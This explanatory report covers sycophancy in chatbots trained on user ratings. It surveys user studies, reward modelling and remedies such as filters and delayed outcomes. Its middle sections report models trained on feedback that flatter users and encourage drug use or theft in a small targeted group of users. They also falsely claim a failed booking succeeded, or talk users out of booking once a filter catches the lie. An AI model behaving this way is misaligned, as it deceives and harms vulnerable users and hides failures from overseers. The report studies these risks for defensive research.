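Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a less visible preference in 15,000 comparisons made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had a language model label the answers for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which answer was chosen. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points when the others were equal, but training can amplify a small preference. By the earlier formula, with β at 0.1, if the model is equally likely to give either of two answers before training and people prefer one of them 56 per cent of the time, the trained model gives that one about 92 per cent of the time.

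Those choices came from paid workers in the early years of chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three later experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how people respond when a chatbot takes their side. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot.

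Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chats, those who had talked to the supportive chatbot were 13 per cent more willing to use it again, 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Their ratings would have rewarded the chatbot for advice that made reconciliation less likely.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, as with a thumbs rating. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues came closer to a side-by-side choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, and the published test statistic implies that the other two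 received about 25 and 20 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the sycophantic chatbot over either of the others roughly 70 per cent of the time, a bigger lead than Grok 4.1 had over its predecessor. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

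#### How much agreement people want

Other experiments suggest that this preference has a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with added instructions and one without. About 400 people used one version each, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement kept to the truth in 81.9 per cent of cases, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, but with about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference.

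In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic choices, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

Even the ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for what the person was already inclined to do. It still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because they learned something from the advice and allowed for its slant. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

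These results are compatible if approval rises as a chatbot becomes more supportive, up to about the level of current models, and then levels off or falls. The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a quarrel may want support more than someone choosing investments. If approval peaks this way, that would limit how much flattery a release test rewards, because users would reject a candidate that flattered them too much. A reward model trained on few excessively flattering answers would not learn this limit, so over-optimization could make the chat model more flattering than users prefer.

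Users also differ in how they respond to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT. About 9.5 per cent of the discussions expressed serious concern, for instance that the chatbot validated harmful thoughts, while some users welcomed its support as a kind of therapy. A single reward model that doesn't distinguish between these users will tend to favour what the majority prefers.

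### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model that can tell users apart may treat some of them worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the team trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

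The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tests. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted an excuse to take drugs or steal. In another test, users asked it to book a trip with a tool that always failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk them out of going.

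The team then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy-style chats reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information, and gave them the harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice. An average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

The earlier formula for ideal training helps explain why such a small group is enough, because it applies to each prompt separately, however common the prompt is. If susceptible users are rare, the model may take longer to learn what they reward, but the ideal answer for them stays the same as long as something in the conversation identifies them. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, while a user's own messages can reveal a great deal about that user.

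Side-by-side choices don't remove this risk. If a user who wants permission to start smoking sees one cautious answer and one encouraging answer, they may pick the encouraging one and reward it directly. But Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and instructed them what to like, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but doesn't measure how many real users would give it.

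#### A later test on more models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these tests and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or sycophantic answers. The team measured how much worse each model treated those users than the rest, and how this gap changed with model size.

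| Test | Correlation between size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Life coach for people with personal problems | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice on a risky action | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

When acting as life coaches, larger models exploited susceptible users less than smaller models did, but in the other two tests they exploited them more. The team traced the reversal partly to the chatbot's role and partly to how openly the prompt identified a susceptible user. The life-coach prompt described the user's character, while in the other tests the model had to infer it from the user's writing, which larger models may do better. All the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, so the trend may not hold at that size.

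The source of the training answers also mattered. A model that learns only from answers it has just written can't reinforce a harmful answer it never gives, so its earlier safety training offers some protection. Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on answers from elsewhere bypassed this protection. A company that applies DPO directly to old side-by-side choices could have the same problem, because an earlier model wrote those answers.

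### Careless and inconsistent choices

Young described sometimes picking an answer at random when in a hurry, partly because reading both answers on an iPad meant scrolling sideways. Young was interrupted by another comparison while writing this complaint. This is one person's account and doesn't show how many other users do the same.

If a share c of users click carelessly, choosing at random, a model's lead over 50 per cent shrinks to (1 − c) of its true size, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it is multiplied by 1 / (1 − c)². For example, if a third of users click at random, a true win rate of 60 per cent appears as about 57 per cent, and a test that needed 200 comparisons now needs about 450. With the volume reported for ChatGPT, OpenAI could easily collect the extra comparisons.

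Measuring the carelessness is harder. Two ChatGPT users almost never see the same pair of answers, so the company can't check whether they agree, but it can ask other people to judge the same pair a user saw. Chiang and colleagues did this for samples of votes from Chatbot Arena, using experts who checked the answers against outside sources. The experts agreed with the visitors' votes in 72 to 83 per cent of cases and with each other in 79 to 90 per cent, so most of these visitors were clearly not clicking at random. But they had come to the site to compare models, while a ChatGPT user is usually trying to do something else.

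Agreement among paid annotators isn't perfect either. If two people each pick the better answer with probability q and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

If every disagreement were a mistake, the 73 per cent agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors would mean that each picked the better answer about 84 per cent of the time. If a third of them had clicked at random, agreement would have been only about 60 per cent. But some people disagree because they want different things. Shi and colleagues gave annotators a checklist of what the original user had wanted, and the annotators still agreed in only 63 per cent of cases, though ties may account for part of the disagreement.

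Asking the same person to make the same choice twice would help separate carelessness from differences in taste. Someone who reverses a choice a week later was probably guessing or had no strong preference. No chatbot company appears to have published such a test of its users.

### Who doesn't answer

Random clicks only weaken a result, but the result can reverse if the users who answer have different preferences from those who don't. Suppose one user in ten answers the comparison screen, and these users prefer the new model 56 per cent of the time, while the others would prefer it 48 per cent of the time. The new model wins the vote, yet users overall would prefer it only 48.8 per cent of the time. Collecting more votes from the same kinds of people would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

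In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about giving feedback. More than three quarters were under 35, 63 per cent were men, and 41 per cent had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Those who had were more likely to have sent written comments. Among the 78 who hadn't used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them. The survey doesn't represent all users, since the team recruited partly on AI forums and screened people on a paid panel for having given feedback. It also took place when relatively few people had tried ChatGPT.

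The way a company asks also affects who answers. In 2023, ChatGPT asked users who regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same, so those comparisons came only from people who had wanted another answer. The current screen appears without the user requesting it, so it also reaches people who would never look for a feedback button. But users in a hurry can still skip the question, and their needs may differ from those of people with time to read two answers.

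A company can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, such as speakers of a particular language, but weighting can't correct for differences the company hasn't recorded, such as how rushed someone was. An A/B test of later behaviour avoids the problem because it counts everyone in each test group, including those who never rate anything.

### What users know that annotators don't

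Despite these problems, users know better than annotators what they wanted, and they often explain what went wrong in their next message. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In 26.5 per cent of messages, the user asked again with a clarification or criticism. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise.

According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had reported as untrue, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. User feedback therefore helped train a ChatGPT model by 2023, about two years before the thumbs-based reward of April 2025. That feedback helped identify errors rather than reward whatever users liked.

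#### WildFeedback

Shi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, turned ordinary complaints into preference data. They had GPT-4 search 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs that the user was satisfied, such as thanks, or dissatisfied, such as a request for a revision. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. GPT-4 then summarized what the user had wanted and wrote a better answer using this summary. Each training pair labeled the new answer as preferred and the one that had prompted the complaint as rejected.

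This produced 20,281 pairs without anyone clicking on a comparison screen. Training on them raised the small model Phi 3's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent, and its ArenaHard score from 15.4 to 32.4 per cent. But training on preferences supplied entirely by GPT-4 raised the same scores to 32.5 and 30.5 per cent, so the users' complaints may have added only about two points to each. GPT-4 models also judged the tests, and the original users never saw the new answers written to match their preferences.

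#### Meta's RLHI

Jin and colleagues at Meta developed a related method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, a Llama model rewrote its answer in response to the user's complaint, and DPO trained it to prefer the rewrite. In the other, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations.

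The team had ten people judge 50 turns each. The judges preferred the first version to the original Llama model in 72.6 per cent of cases, and the second version to the original in 74.0 per cent. Ten people is a small sample of users, but the margins are large.

Much of the improvement didn't depend on the complaints. The team used an AI judge to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained Llama model won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons. It won 46.3 per cent after training on rewrites made without the user's complaint, and 52.0 per cent after training on rewrites made with it. The complaints account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. They helped most with personalization, which annotators who don't know the user can't easily supply.

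Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. A company may therefore learn more from a few comparisons by each of many users than from a large number by its most enthusiastic raters.

### Remedies

#### Low weights

Giving user approval a lower weight may reduce the benefit about as much as the harm. In Meta's experiment with hearts, reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss in the helpfulness score by about 70 per cent and the gain in hearts by about 65 per cent.

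A low weight also offers less protection in individual conversations than it appears to. If approval has weight w and all other rewards share the rest, training favours a harmful answer over a safe one when:

w × gain in approval > (1 − w) × loss in other rewards

With w at 0.1, the gain in approval has to be more than nine times the loss. This is a strong safeguard if the other rewards penalize the harm, but if they don't, the loss is zero and any positive weight on approval is enough. Several low weights can also add up, as they may have done in the GPT-4o update.

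#### Filters

In RLHI, training on the rewrites improved the main score by 23.4 points when reward models removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without this filtering. Users sometimes contradict their earlier requests, ask for something harmful or give unhelpful corrections, and the unfiltered model learned from those messages too.

Williams and colleagues had less success against manipulation. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the bad behaviour but didn't reliably stop it. In the booking test, the filter caught false claims of success, so the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder to detect and still avoided a bad rating. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

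#### Delayed outcomes

A company can also measure what happens to users after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every other day for three weeks or to use no chatbot. People assigned a sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better after their conversations than people assigned a neutral one. But by the end of the study they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small, but ratings given right after each chat would have favored the sycophantic chatbot.

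The choice of outcome matters as much as the delay. Return visits are a poor check on sycophancy because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Cursor measures whether code stays in a project, which suits its purpose better, but a conversation about a marriage leaves no comparable record. Delayed rewards are also difficult to train on. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce clear results.

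#### Separate checks for sycophancy

Public tests can miss what a model has learned from its users. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored about the same after training as before on sycophancy and toxicity tests. Adding safety examples improved some of these scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most standard safety scores didn't predict which models would exploit users after training. The exception was an existing sycophancy test, which predicted the results well when a model had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

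Williams and colleagues therefore suggest examining conversations like those used in training, which contain the cues the model has learned to respond to. Usually only the company can do this, because it holds the conversations.

People can also judge sycophancy when asked about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tested a questionnaire on chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic. The ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of a more sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95 per cent of the time. A company could ask a sample of users these questions as well as which answer they prefer, and hold back a candidate that wins the vote but is rated as too sycophantic.
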